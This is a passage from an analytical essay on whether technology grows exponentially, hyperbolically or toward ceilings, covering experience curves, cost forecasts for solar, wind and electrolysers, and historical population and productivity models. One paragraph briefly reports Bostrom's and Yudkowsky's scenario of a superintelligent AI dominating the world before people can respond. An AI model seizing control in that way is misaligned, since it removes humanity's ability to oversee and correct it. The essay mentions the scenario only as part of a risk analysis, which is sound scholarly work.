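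These errors tend to make the estimated ceiling too low, because fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field. The review also mentions lookup tables that give the uncertainty for a known measurement error and a known portion of the curve, but these tables assume that the curve is logistic. A logistic curve grows fastest at 50 percent of its ceiling, while the Gompertz curve, another common S-curve in the review by Tsai and colleagues, grows fastest at 37 percent. A forecaster who correctly identifies the moment of fastest growth would therefore expect the technology to double from that point under a logistic curve, but to rise 2.7-fold under a Gompertz curve.

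An exponential record therefore cannot be used to rule out a nearby ceiling or to locate one. Limits from physics are valuable because they do not come from fitting a curve, but they are so high that their value is limited.

### One S-curve after another

Even a real plateau may be temporary. Lloyd credits the long rise of computing power to a variety of technologies, of which integrated circuits were the most recent. If a new technology starts to improve rapidly whenever an old one levels off, many S-curves can add up to a long exponential.

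Even if each technology follows an S-curve, technology as a whole can follow exponential, power-law or hyperbolic growth, depending on the timing of successive rises. Suppose each technology raises performance tenfold before it flattens. If a successor completes its rise every 30 years, performance grows exponentially in the long run, at about 8 percent a year. If each rise takes twice as long as the one before, performance follows a power law in time with an exponent of about 3.3. If each rise takes half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic.

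A one-kilogram computer could improve tenfold about 40 times before reaching Lloyd's limit, but the chain of successor technologies may end long before then. Vinding notes that silicon transistors are close to their physical limits and that it isn't clear whether anything can replace them.

There is some evidence that progress comes in steps. Tsai and colleagues describe a study by Sood and colleagues of 25 technologies in six markets, including car batteries, printers and computer memory. Sood and colleagues' "step and wait" model, in which performance stands still for a while and then jumps, predicted the last five years of data better than the logistic curve, the Gompertz curve or Moore's law. Someone who looked at a technology only during a wait would easily mistake the wait for a permanent limit.

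Flattening is common. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting technology with neural networks, cites work by Andersen that found S-curves in 56 groups of technologies, from chemicals to non-industrial fields. But a curve can level off while the technology keeps improving. Several of the forecasts the paper lists are based on patent counts, and inventors may file fewer patents on a technology even as its performance improves. One firm's products can also stop improving while a rival's overtake them.

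A component can likewise level off while the whole machine keeps improving, so a plateau in engines is not enough to show that aircraft have stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues, in another study reviewed by Tsai and colleagues, modelled airliners and their turbofan engines together, letting progress in each affect the other. They fitted the model to data from 1960 to 1998, and it predicted later performance better than separate logistic curves or Moore's law did. A later version treated an airliner's fuel efficiency as the joint result of its engines, aerodynamics and weight, and also gave better predictions.

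Thorstad's bottlenecks, by contrast, suggest that progress levels off, because one component that cannot improve may hold back all the rest. Engineers can avoid this limit only if they find a design that does without that component. The airliner studies tested predictions over less than two decades, which is too short to show how often that happens.

### What a plateau does to the risk

The ceilings that physics sets are far too high to protect a system with a fixed limit. If all energy use stayed on Earth, the oceans would boil more than nine centuries before demand reached the output of the Sun. Lloyd, Krauss and Starkman don't suggest that the ceilings would protect such a system, because they were asking only what is possible.

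Thorstad comes closest to claiming that the ceiling is low enough to keep AI from becoming dangerous. Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligent system could emerge so quickly that it would dominate the world before anyone could respond. Thorstad says that without explosive growth, rivals would have time to catch up and people to react. He adds that the system might be too weak to destroy humanity, which is hard to do. Even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon, he notes, would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. But these arguments only put the burden of proof on those who expect disaster. They don't establish that AI will level off below the dangerous point, and slower growth could still take it past that point later.

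A ceiling on technology helps less against small risks of catastrophe that accumulate over time. If the hazard rate is still positive when technology levels off, and nothing else lowers it, catastrophe is certain in the long run. The same is true in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model when growth stops.

Suppose that the hazard is proportional to the level of technology and starts at one in 100,000 a year, and that technology initially grows at about 2 percent a year. The table gives the time until the cumulative chance of catastrophe reaches 50 and 95 percent.

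| Growth of technology | Long-run hazard per year | 50 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 69,300 years | 299,600 years |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10 | 0.01% | 7,050 years | 30,100 years |
| Logistic, ceiling of 100 | 0.1% | 920 years | 3,230 years |
| Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | 1% | 400 years | 640 years |
| Exponential | keeps rising | 360 years | 430 years |
| Linear, no ceiling | keeps rising | 2,580 years | 5,420 years |

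A ceiling of 1,000 hardly changes the median survival time, because half of all civilizations are gone soon after technology gets near that level. A ceiling of 10 changes it greatly. Linear growth has no ceiling, yet it gives better odds of survival for thousands of years than fast growth that stops at 100, because over such periods the level technology has reached matters more than whether it ever stops rising.

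The hazard might also keep rising after the technological frontier stops advancing, as more people acquire existing technology, or it might fall if people keep improving their safeguards.

Thorstad gives no estimate of the yearly risk that would remain once progress has slowed. Vinding allows that civilization may last more than a trillion years after its brief period of growth, but he doesn't say how low the hazard would have to be. If the hazard were constant, it could be no higher than about one in 1.4 trillion a year for civilization to have an even chance of lasting a trillion years.

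## Which growth law individual technologies follow

Each of the four views above assumes something about how technology grows. Researchers can test such assumptions for individual technologies because firms and governments have recorded the cost and output of many products for decades. Most tests compare the generalized Moore's law, which relates cost to time, with Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production.

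### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran one of the broadest of these tests. They gathered yearly figures on the production and inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 products, among them transistors, solar panels, aluminium, industrial chemicals and beer. Each record covers between 10 and 39 years. They tried six formulas, which differ in what the cost depends on:

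- time alone (Moore's law)
- cumulative production (Wright's law)
- cumulative production a year earlier
- the current year's production (Goddard's law, which attributes progress to economies of scale)
- cumulative and current production together
- cumulative production and time together

They compared the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year, forecast the cost in every later year on record and measured the errors, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits the complete record, because a formula with an extra constant can fit the past well and still predict badly. The last formula on the list had this problem, and its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it.

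Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The errors of Moore's law grew a little faster as the forecasts got longer, though this difference was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's law did worse than the others over short periods. Errors varied about ten times as much between products as between formulas.

The near tie is surprising because the two laws suggest different causes. If progress comes with time, a government that wants cheap solar panels can wait for them, but if it comes from production, somebody has to make and buy expensive panels first.

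### Why the two laws agree

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws become the same law if production grows exponentially. Suppose that cumulative production X grows at a continuous rate r, while cost C falls at a continuous rate m:

X = X₀·e^(rt)

C = C₀·e^(−mt)

The first equation gives t = ln(X/X₀)/r. Putting this into the second gives

C = C₀·(X/X₀)^(−m/r)

This is Wright's law with exponent b = m/r, so cost falls at the rate m = b·r. While production grows exponentially at rate r, the cost record alone can't show whether time or production is responsible for the decline.

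If a product's cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, b is about 0.322. If cumulative production also grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year, it doubles every 2.8 years. The cost then falls at a rate of 0.322 × 0.25, or about 8 percent a year, and halves every 8.6 years.

If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cost follows a power law in time. With an exponent of 0.322, cumulative output must rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.322), or about 8.6, to halve the cost. Because annual output is constant, the factory's age must rise by the same factor. If the factory has been open for ten years, its cost will reach half the present level in year 86 and a quarter in year 742.

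Real production is much closer to the first case, since Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost every product. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, confirmed Sahal's identity on 51 products. The table compares the Wright exponents they measured for some of these products with the values the identity gives.

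| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Measured exponent b | m/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Aluminium (primary) | 2% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Laser diodes | 25% | 128% | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The match is poorest for laser diodes and wind turbines, whose production grew very unevenly. But cumulative production is usually much smoother than yearly output, because adding up many years evens out the yearly swings. For styrene, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 8.9 percentage points for annual output and 0.8 for cumulative output. This smoothness makes cumulative production hard to tell apart from a simple time trend.

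Lafond and colleagues also compared the forecasts of the two laws. They supplied Wright's law with the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would not have, and it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. An earlier study by Alberth had found experience curves vastly superior to a time trend, but neither of these tests supports that finding.

### How large the errors are

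Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat Moore's law as a random walk with drift. Every year the logarithm of cost, y, changes by a fixed amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The older method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs, which assumes that cost returns to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent, so each forecast starts from the latest cost. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

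It also gives a formula for how wrong a forecast will be. If a forecaster estimates the drift from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is approximately

K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The second comes from having misjudged the drift, and it is the larger of the two once the forecast looks further ahead than the record looks back.

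For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues have 40 yearly price changes, with a drift of −0.121 and a K of 0.153. The central forecast is that the price will fall 91 percent in 20 years. The bracket equals 30, so the typical error is 0.153 × √30, or 0.84, which means a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Within that error, the fall is between 79 and 96 percent.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method with 6,391 hindcasts on 53 products, none more than 20 years ahead. They estimated each drift from only five yearly changes to get as many forecasts as possible. Once they allowed for the tendency of one year's shock to resemble the next, the errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the theory predicts. Trends sometimes broke, but not often enough to make the forecasts useless.

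They also found that products that improve faster are less predictable. The logarithm of the cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 0.84 a year, but the yearly shocks had a standard deviation of 0.83. Shocks that large can make an exponential trend hard to distinguish from other patterns over a few years.

### How the solar forecast turned out

Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law and data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar systems. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

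In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) put the average cost of solar electricity across countries at 9.7 cents in 2022. That is twice the roughly 4.8 cents the forecast trend would have reached by then, though still within the range. The comparison is rough because the 2022 average counts every country equally, regardless of how much solar power it has, and isn't limited to home systems. Nagy and colleagues estimated that industrial systems produce electricity at about two thirds of the cost of home systems. If the 2022 figure mostly reflects large plants, the forecast was off by a factor of three.

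Farmer and Lafond give a solar panel price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and a past decline of about 10 percent a year. Ten more years at that rate would have brought the price down to $0.29. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical cost of $0.26 for 2023, and adjusting for inflation between the two studies would make it slightly lower still. The price therefore stayed close to the exponential trend and ended slightly below it.

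But the cost of solar electricity also depends on interest rates, sunshine, and the cost of installation, permits and other equipment, which together now cost up to 3.5 times as much as the panels. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about 0.8 cents in 2050. If the cost fell to that level by a constant percentage a year from 9.7 cents in 2022, it would be about 4.8 cents in 2030. The 2013 forecast of 2 cents therefore looks too low, although its range included 4.8 cents.

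### Technologies that improve slowly or not at all

Christopher Magee's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measures performance instead of unit cost, such as the energy a battery stores per kilogram. The group sorts inventions into domains, each of which serves one function using one body of knowledge. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report that performance in the domains measured so far improves exponentially, at rates from 3 to 65 percent a year. Performance doubles in about 23 years at the slowest rate and in less than a year and a half at the fastest.

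In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) review evidence from 30 domains and conclude that long-run improvement is a random walk around an exponential. They think many S-curves in earlier studies described single firms, components or short periods. Their own curves use only record-breaking products, so one firm's stalled product line doesn't flatten the trend.

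They also predict improvement rates for 1,757 domains that cover almost the whole US patent system, based on how central each domain's patents are in the citation network. The predicted rates range from 1.9 percent a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8 percent for a type of network software. The method assumes exponential improvement and estimates only its rate, so these predictions aren't evidence that the 1,757 domains improve exponentially. The domains with measured rates account for less than 15 percent of US patents.

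Some products hardly improve. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 products and set aside 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including crude oil, petrol, refined sugar and maize. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States doubled or tripled. A few of the 13 may have been improving too unsteadily for the test to detect. For example, the cost of Brazilian ethanol fell by about 5 percent a year but fluctuated widely.

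Coal power shows how progress in one part of a technology can stop lowering its overall cost. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) breaks down the cost of coal power in the United States from 1882 to 2006. The first plants turned less than 3 percent of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the average was about a third, and it has stayed there. Building a plant became cheaper until 1970 and then more expensive until 1990, partly because of pollution controls. The price of coal fluctuated without a long-term trend. However cheap the plants become, the price of coal puts a fluctuating floor under the cost of the electricity.

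The cost of wind power may have a floor too. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper every year, while the cost of installing them and connecting everything else has not fallen. They suggest that bigger turbines cost less per unit of power but are harder to put up. If both trends continue, wind electricity will cost about 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2050 and never much less than 3.5 cents.

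A floor like this is easy to miss in a short record. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $60 falls by 4 percent a year and $40 never changes. The total falls by 2.4 percent a year at first. After 50 years it is about $48 and falling by only 0.7 percent a year.

### What could separate the two laws

The two laws make different predictions once production stops growing exponentially. Suppose cumulative production of the product in the earlier example has grown 25 percent a year for a long time, and annual output then stays at its latest level. The table shows how far the cost falls after that.

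| Years since output stopped growing | Moore's law | Wright's law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 55% | 33% |
| 20 | 80% | 44% |
| 40 | 96% | 54% |

Even after such a clean break, it would take a long time to determine which law a single product follows. After ten years, the cost under Wright's law is 1.5 times the cost under Moore's law, but shocks as large as those in solar panel prices would typically throw forecasts off by a factor of 1.7 over the same period. Researchers therefore need many breaks, or very large ones, to distinguish between the two laws.

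Breaks also help separate cause from effect. People buy more of a product when it gets cheaper, so falling costs can drive production rather than the reverse. Suppose that outside research lowers a product's cost by 8 percent a year, that each 1 percent fall in price raises sales by 2 percent, and that sales would grow by 9 percent a year at a constant price. Production then grows by 25 percent a year. The data would fit Wright's law perfectly, with an exponent of 0.32, even if the manufacturer had learned nothing from experience.

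The Second World War offers better evidence, because military demand rather than falling prices drove production. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer studied the cost of military products during the war. According to Singh and colleagues, the study found that experience and an independent time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer add that Wright's law and an overall exponential trend had roughly the same predictive power in the study.

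If the true law is a mixture, costs would keep falling exponentially after production levelled off, but more slowly than before. It is hard to infer how much more slowly from wartime data, because output grew exceptionally fast and experience probably accounted for a larger share of the progress than it would in peacetime.

Other evidence favours models based on time. Magee and colleagues found exponential improvement in domains where the number of patents a year did not grow exponentially, which is hard to reconcile with Wright's law if patents are a fair measure of experience. Funk and Magee found that some technologies improved a great deal before anyone produced them in quantity. Wright's law could still hold for improvements made in factories without accounting for those made in laboratories.

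Solar power should eventually provide another test of Moore's law against Wright's law. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at their current exponential rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Moore's law, the slowdown doesn't affect the cost of solar electricity, which reaches 0.8 cents in 2050. Under Wright's law, with plausible scenarios for production, the cost reaches 1.2 to 1.5 cents. They call this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

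To apply Wright's law, a forecaster must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main types have little in common, since alkaline electrolysers use cheap nickel while PEM electrolysers need platinum and iridium. Chinese and Western manufacturers may also learn separately if governments restrict trade and the movement of engineers. A forecaster could therefore fit one learning curve to all electrolysers, or four curves, one for each type in each region.

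Whether alkaline and PEM machines are modelled with one shared learning curve or separate ones can matter more than the learning rate. Suppose that all growth is in alkaline machines and that total capacity doubles five times. With a learning rate of 20 percent per doubling, a shared curve makes PEM machines 67 percent cheaper. With separate curves they get no cheaper, because nobody has built any more of them. Changing the learning rate to 15 or 25 percent would only change the shared curve's forecast price drop to 56 or 76 percent.

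Most of the cost of an electrolysis project lies outside these core machines, in supporting equipment, engineering and construction. Atouife and Jenkins think that construction crews mostly learn locally, whereas improvements in supporting equipment may spread worldwide. The history of nuclear power suggests that this difference is real, since reactors have become more expensive globally but cheaper in South Korea.

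### Why costs might follow a power law

Wright's law is an empirical pattern that several theories try to explain. In Muth's theory, the oldest discussed here, a technology has a single part. Engineers try new versions at random, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and keep one only if it is cheaper than the current version.

If the current cost is a fraction c of the original, the next attempt has a chance c of succeeding, and a success halves the cost on average, so the expected reduction per attempt is c²/2. Once the cost has halved, successes are half as frequent and save half as much, so progress is four times slower. After t attempts, the average cost is exactly 1/(1 + t) of the original, so it falls to a tenth after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

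McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, extend the model to machines with many parts. Changing one part also changes the cost of others, so that d parts change together, and engineers keep the change only if the combined cost of those d parts falls. Good combinations become rare quickly as d rises, because several parts have to turn out cheap at once. In the long run, cost is proportional to

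t^(−1/(γd))

where γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If γd is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If γd is 3, doubling it cuts the cost by 21 percent, close to the 20 percent that is typical of industrial data. The total number of parts makes no difference to the exponent. A machine with a thousand parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each part affects equally few others.

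In real designs, some parts have more connections than others. The part that is hardest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. It rarely gets cheaper, but when it does, the saving can be large. Designs with one such bottleneck therefore improve in jumps, while designs with several parts that are equally hard to improve progress more steadily.

In this model, t counts attempts, so the path of cost over time depends on how often engineers make them. Wright's law follows if engineers make attempts in proportion to the number of units produced. If they make the same number of attempts every year, cost follows a power law in time. In the growth equation dA/dt = c·A^φ, where A is one divided by cost, this means φ = 1 − γd, or −2 for a technology with the usual 20 percent fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. Cost falls exponentially only if the cumulative number of attempts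 grows exponentially. If that number grows 12 percent a year and γd is 3, cost falls by about 4 percent a year.

Basnet and Magee try to explain that exponential growth with a model in which inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, so a larger stock of ideas offers more combinations. Science keeps adding basic ideas, without which the combinations would run out. Every technology draws on the same stock, but those whose parts interact strongly use it more slowly, and physical scaling laws also favour some technologies over others. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, an empirical study of technological domains, supports the prediction about interacting parts.

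Random search and recombination are both plausible, but a good fit to a cost curve is only weak evidence for either. Novikov makes this point about learning curves in general. In his model, experience is the set of situations a learner has mastered, and the shape of the curve depends mainly on how often each situation occurs. For example, if a mechanic faces 100 equally common faults and masters each one the first time it appears, the share of jobs involving an unfamiliar fault shrinks exponentially, to 37 percent after 100 jobs and 5 percent after 300. If some faults are much rarer than others, the mechanic keeps meeting new ones and the share shrinks as a power law. When the frequency of the k-th most common fault is proportional to 1/k², for instance, halving the share takes about four times as many jobs.

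The two mechanics learn in the same way and differ only in the work they do. Novikov identifies three mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape, and concludes that a system's learning curve alone is not enough to infer how the system learns.

### What the records leave open

The available data favour technologies that succeeded. Much of the database behind these tests comes from published experience curves, and researchers tend to publish curves for products that got cheaper. Farmer and Lafond then removed the products that had not improved. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data, which excluded inventions that failed sooner. The tests can therefore show how successful technologies improve, but not how likely a new one is to succeed. Data on industrial chemicals from a single 1972 book also make up a large part of the sample.

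Unit cost is an imperfect measure too. A modern television does far more than one from 1960, and a price also includes the seller's profit. Farmer and Lafond think better data would make the forecasts more accurate, and they are probably right if the problem is mostly noise. But if quality improves faster in some decades than in others, correcting for quality could also change the shape of the curve.

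Tests of other measures also have problems. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, found that the working lifetimes of spacecraft doubled every seven years, and that Wright's law fitted barely better than Moore's. They dated each craft by the year it stopped working, to avoid underestimating the lifetimes of craft still in service. But the first craft in the data flew in 1959, so one that stopped working in 1965 can't have lasted longer than about six years. This limit on early lifetimes must account for some of the apparent progress. Among missions led by NASA since the early 1990s, the doubling time was 17 years.

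The biggest gap for the argument about finite systems is that none of the six formulas in the 2013 test makes cost a power of time. The records show that an exponential forecasts well over one or two decades, but not that it forecasts better than a power law in time would.

A single technology's cost record is usually too short to show whether it follows an exponential or a power law. Suppose a product is 20 years old when its record begins, and its cost follows a power law in time, falling at an average rate of 10 percent a year over the next 20 years. The cost would fall at 11.7 percent a year in the first decade and 8.3 percent in the second. With shocks as large as those in solar prices, the standard error of that 3.4-point difference would be 6.8 points. Detecting the slowdown at two standard errors would take about 16 independent products of this kind. The existing database may be large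 enough for such a test, if researchers can agree on when each technology began.

Over longer periods, a technology may improve faster than a constant exponential. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over many decades, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

Better evidence would come from records that start at a technology's launch, include technologies that failed, and track output and research spending as well as cost. The records would also need to cover periods when production changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Electrolysers could provide some of this evidence if the Chinese and Western industries separate. If costs in each region followed that region's production, experience would be the likely cause. If costs kept falling at the same rate in both regions while one built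 ten times as many machines, time would be the better explanation, unless the two regions' engineers were still learning from each other.

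## Which growth law technology as a whole follows

The risk arguments are about technology in general, which has no cost record, so researchers have used stand-ins: population, economic output, productivity and, most recently, the test scores of AI systems. Population is a reasonable stand-in because, until about two centuries ago, better tools and crops mostly meant that the same land fed more people.

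### Infinite population by 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a short paper in the journal *Science* that gave a date for infinite world population: Friday, 13 November 2026. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster's team thought that people might be different, because they can communicate and work together, so a larger population might cope with nature better than a small one. They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the result to 24 estimates covering the years from the time of Christ to 1958. In year t, the population is

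N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

This is hyperbolic growth, a power law in the time remaining, and corresponds to a φ of about 2 in the growth equation. The yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so each doubling takes about half the remaining time. The formula missed the 24 estimates by about 7 percent on average. The team gave the date a standard error of 5.5 years, and the essay *1960* calls the choice of an exact Friday mostly a joke.

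The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

World population stayed ahead of the formula's forecast for three decades. Umpleby titled a 1987 letter to *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the forecast was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still ahead in 1994. This disagreement is well within the error of the estimates.

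About 8.3 billion people were alive when the day came, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, and the population was growing by a little over 0.8 percent a year, based on UN figures. The growth rate had peaked at more than 2 percent in the early 1960s, just after the paper came out. The UN now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The hyperbola could not have lasted much longer in any case. As *1960* points out, population can't do much more than double in a generation. If a generation is 25 years, growth can be at most 2.8 percent a year, a rate the formula passes in 1991. Actual growth slowed long before reaching that limit, because people chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster's team had estimated that births would have to fall by about half to stop population growth. The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, yet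 the population is still growing, partly because people live longer and fewer children die.

UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describes the failed model as exponential, but it was hyperbolic. An exponential would have predicted the 2026 population very well. Starting from 3 billion in 1960 and growing at the formula's rate for that year, 1.5 percent, it gives 8.1 billion in November 2026. The match is a coincidence, because real growth was faster than 1.5 percent at first and slower later. From the mid-1970s on, the world added a billion people about every 12 years, which is linear growth. World population has therefore looked hyperbolic for two thousand years and linear for fifty, and may soon look like the top of an S-curve.

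The standard error of 5.5 years covered only uncertainty about the constants, not about whether the law itself would hold, and it understated even that uncertainty. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and finds that a hyperbola with its singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well.

### From population to technology

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the hyperbola as a result of invention. Each person has a small chance of having a useful idea, which everyone can then use, so a larger population produces more useful ideas. Better technology then feeds more people. If incomes stay near subsistence, the percentage growth rate of population should be proportional to population size. Kremer tested this on estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate rose by roughly half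 a percentage point for each additional billion people, until richer societies started having fewer children. Von Foerster's formula implies nearly the same figure.

Kremer also found a kind of natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. By 1500, the regions' ranking by technology and population density matched their ranking by initial land and population. The people of Flinders Island had died out. Five regions are a small sample, and they differed in crops and animals as well as size, but the test doesn't depend on ancient growth rates.

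The theory also shows that hyperbolic growth doesn't need a φ above 1. Suppose that the number of people looking for ideas rises as the power m of technology. The growth equation then becomes

dA/dt = c·A^(φ+m)

and growth is hyperbolic whenever φ + m is greater than 1. With φ at 0.5, technology on its own would follow a power law in time. If population rises in proportion to technology (m = 1), the sum is 1.5 and growth is hyperbolic. When rising incomes stopped bringing more children, m fell and this loop broke. The rest of this section is largely about whether anything can take its place.

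David Roodman (2020) applied the idea to economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. His model treats departures from the curve as real shocks, such as plagues, whose effects carry into every later year, whereas earlier fits treated them as measurement errors. The model therefore gives a distribution of futures. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, it has the growth rate rising by nearly half with each doubling of output, and a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Growth in recent decades has been surprisingly slow given the model. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable and could shoot upwards or collapse. Both can happen in a version of the model in which production uses up natural resources.

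The data behind these models are weak. Population figures for most of history are guesses from archaeology and a few scattered censuses. The output figures are weaker still, because historians mostly assume an income near subsistence and multiply it by the population guess. For thousands of years, Roodman's output series is therefore not independent of Kremer's population series. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early numbers are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that a single jump at the Industrial Revolution explains the better-documented part about as well as steady acceleration does. Robin Hanson had earlier fitted the record with a short sequence of exponentials, in which output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry.

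I find the case for some acceleration over ten thousand years convincing. If output had grown at industrial rates for even the two thousand years before 1800, it would have started at less than one person's output. The case for a smooth hyperbola is much weaker. The record contains only two or three jumps in the growth rate, so a series of exponentials, each faster than the last, also fits, and it has no singularity.

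### Growth by addition

Productivity statistics for the last century are much better, and they point in the other direction. Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that economists can't explain by the amount of labour and capital used. Philippon finds that a straight line describes and forecasts it better than the exponential growth economists usually assume, both in the post-war United States and in 23 countries with records going back to 1890. New ideas seem to add a fairly constant amount to productivity instead of multiplying it.

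If productivity starts out growing at 2 percent a year and adds the same amount every year, after 50 years it has doubled and its growth rate has halved to 1 percent. With exponential growth at 2 percent a year, it would have reached 2.7 times its starting level. If growth is linear, the slowdown that has worried economists since the 1970s needs no special cause, because a constant annual increase is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

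Linear growth, which is a power law in time with an exponent of 1, is possible in theory. Groth, Koch and Steger, whose formula for growth between exponential and none appeared earlier, derived such paths from standard economic models by holding population constant. The percentage growth rate then falls at a rate proportional to its own square. They argue that exponential growth looked normal to economists partly because the usual models either include a population that keeps growing or set an exponent to exactly the value that makes growth exponential.

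Philippon's lines show linear growth within an era, which is compatible with acceleration across eras. The lines sometimes break, as in the United States around 1930, when the yearly gain increased. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can approximate an exponential or even a hyperbola over several centuries. Total factor productivity is also only one way to measure technology. Better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines, and if capital earns a third of income, long-run output per worker rises as productivity to the power 1.5. Output per worker therefore curves upward when productivity grows linearly.

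### Research that gets harder

None of these series includes the effort behind the progress. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020) included it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and found that steady growth had needed rapidly growing research effort. Keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Across the whole United States economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity growth has not increased.

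φ follows from the two growth rates. If yearly progress is proportional to research effort times A^φ, the percentage growth rate is proportional to effort divided by A^(1−φ). It stays constant only if effort grows 1 − φ times as fast as technology. For computer chips, whose transistor counts grew by about 35 percent a year while effort grew by about 7 percent, 1 − φ is 0.2 and φ is 0.8. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate 1 − φ at 3.1, so φ is about −2.1.

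At the economy-wide value, research effort must grow by 5 percent a year, doubling every 14 years, to keep productivity growing at 1.6 percent a year. If effort stopped growing, productivity would follow a power law in time with an exponent of about 0.32. The next doubling would take about 150 years instead of 43, and the one after it would take 1,300. Chips would be less affected. They would follow a power law with an exponent of 5, and a thousandfold improvement would take 43 years instead of 20.

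These estimates of φ are rough. φ is higher if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles what they get done, because they duplicate each other's work. Research on medicines may lengthen lives without raising measured productivity, and productivity rises for reasons other than research, such as better management. But the estimate of −2.1 would have to be very wrong for the true value to be 1, the value at which constant effort gives exponential growth.

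So the smooth exponential growth in economic statistics may come more from growth in the research workforce than from technology. That workforce cannot keep growing by 5 percent a year once the world's population peaks, unless something other than people does the research.

### AI progress on four scales

AI is the technology most likely to supply that something, and its progress is unusually well measured. It is also a good example of how much a growth law depends on the metric used to measure progress.

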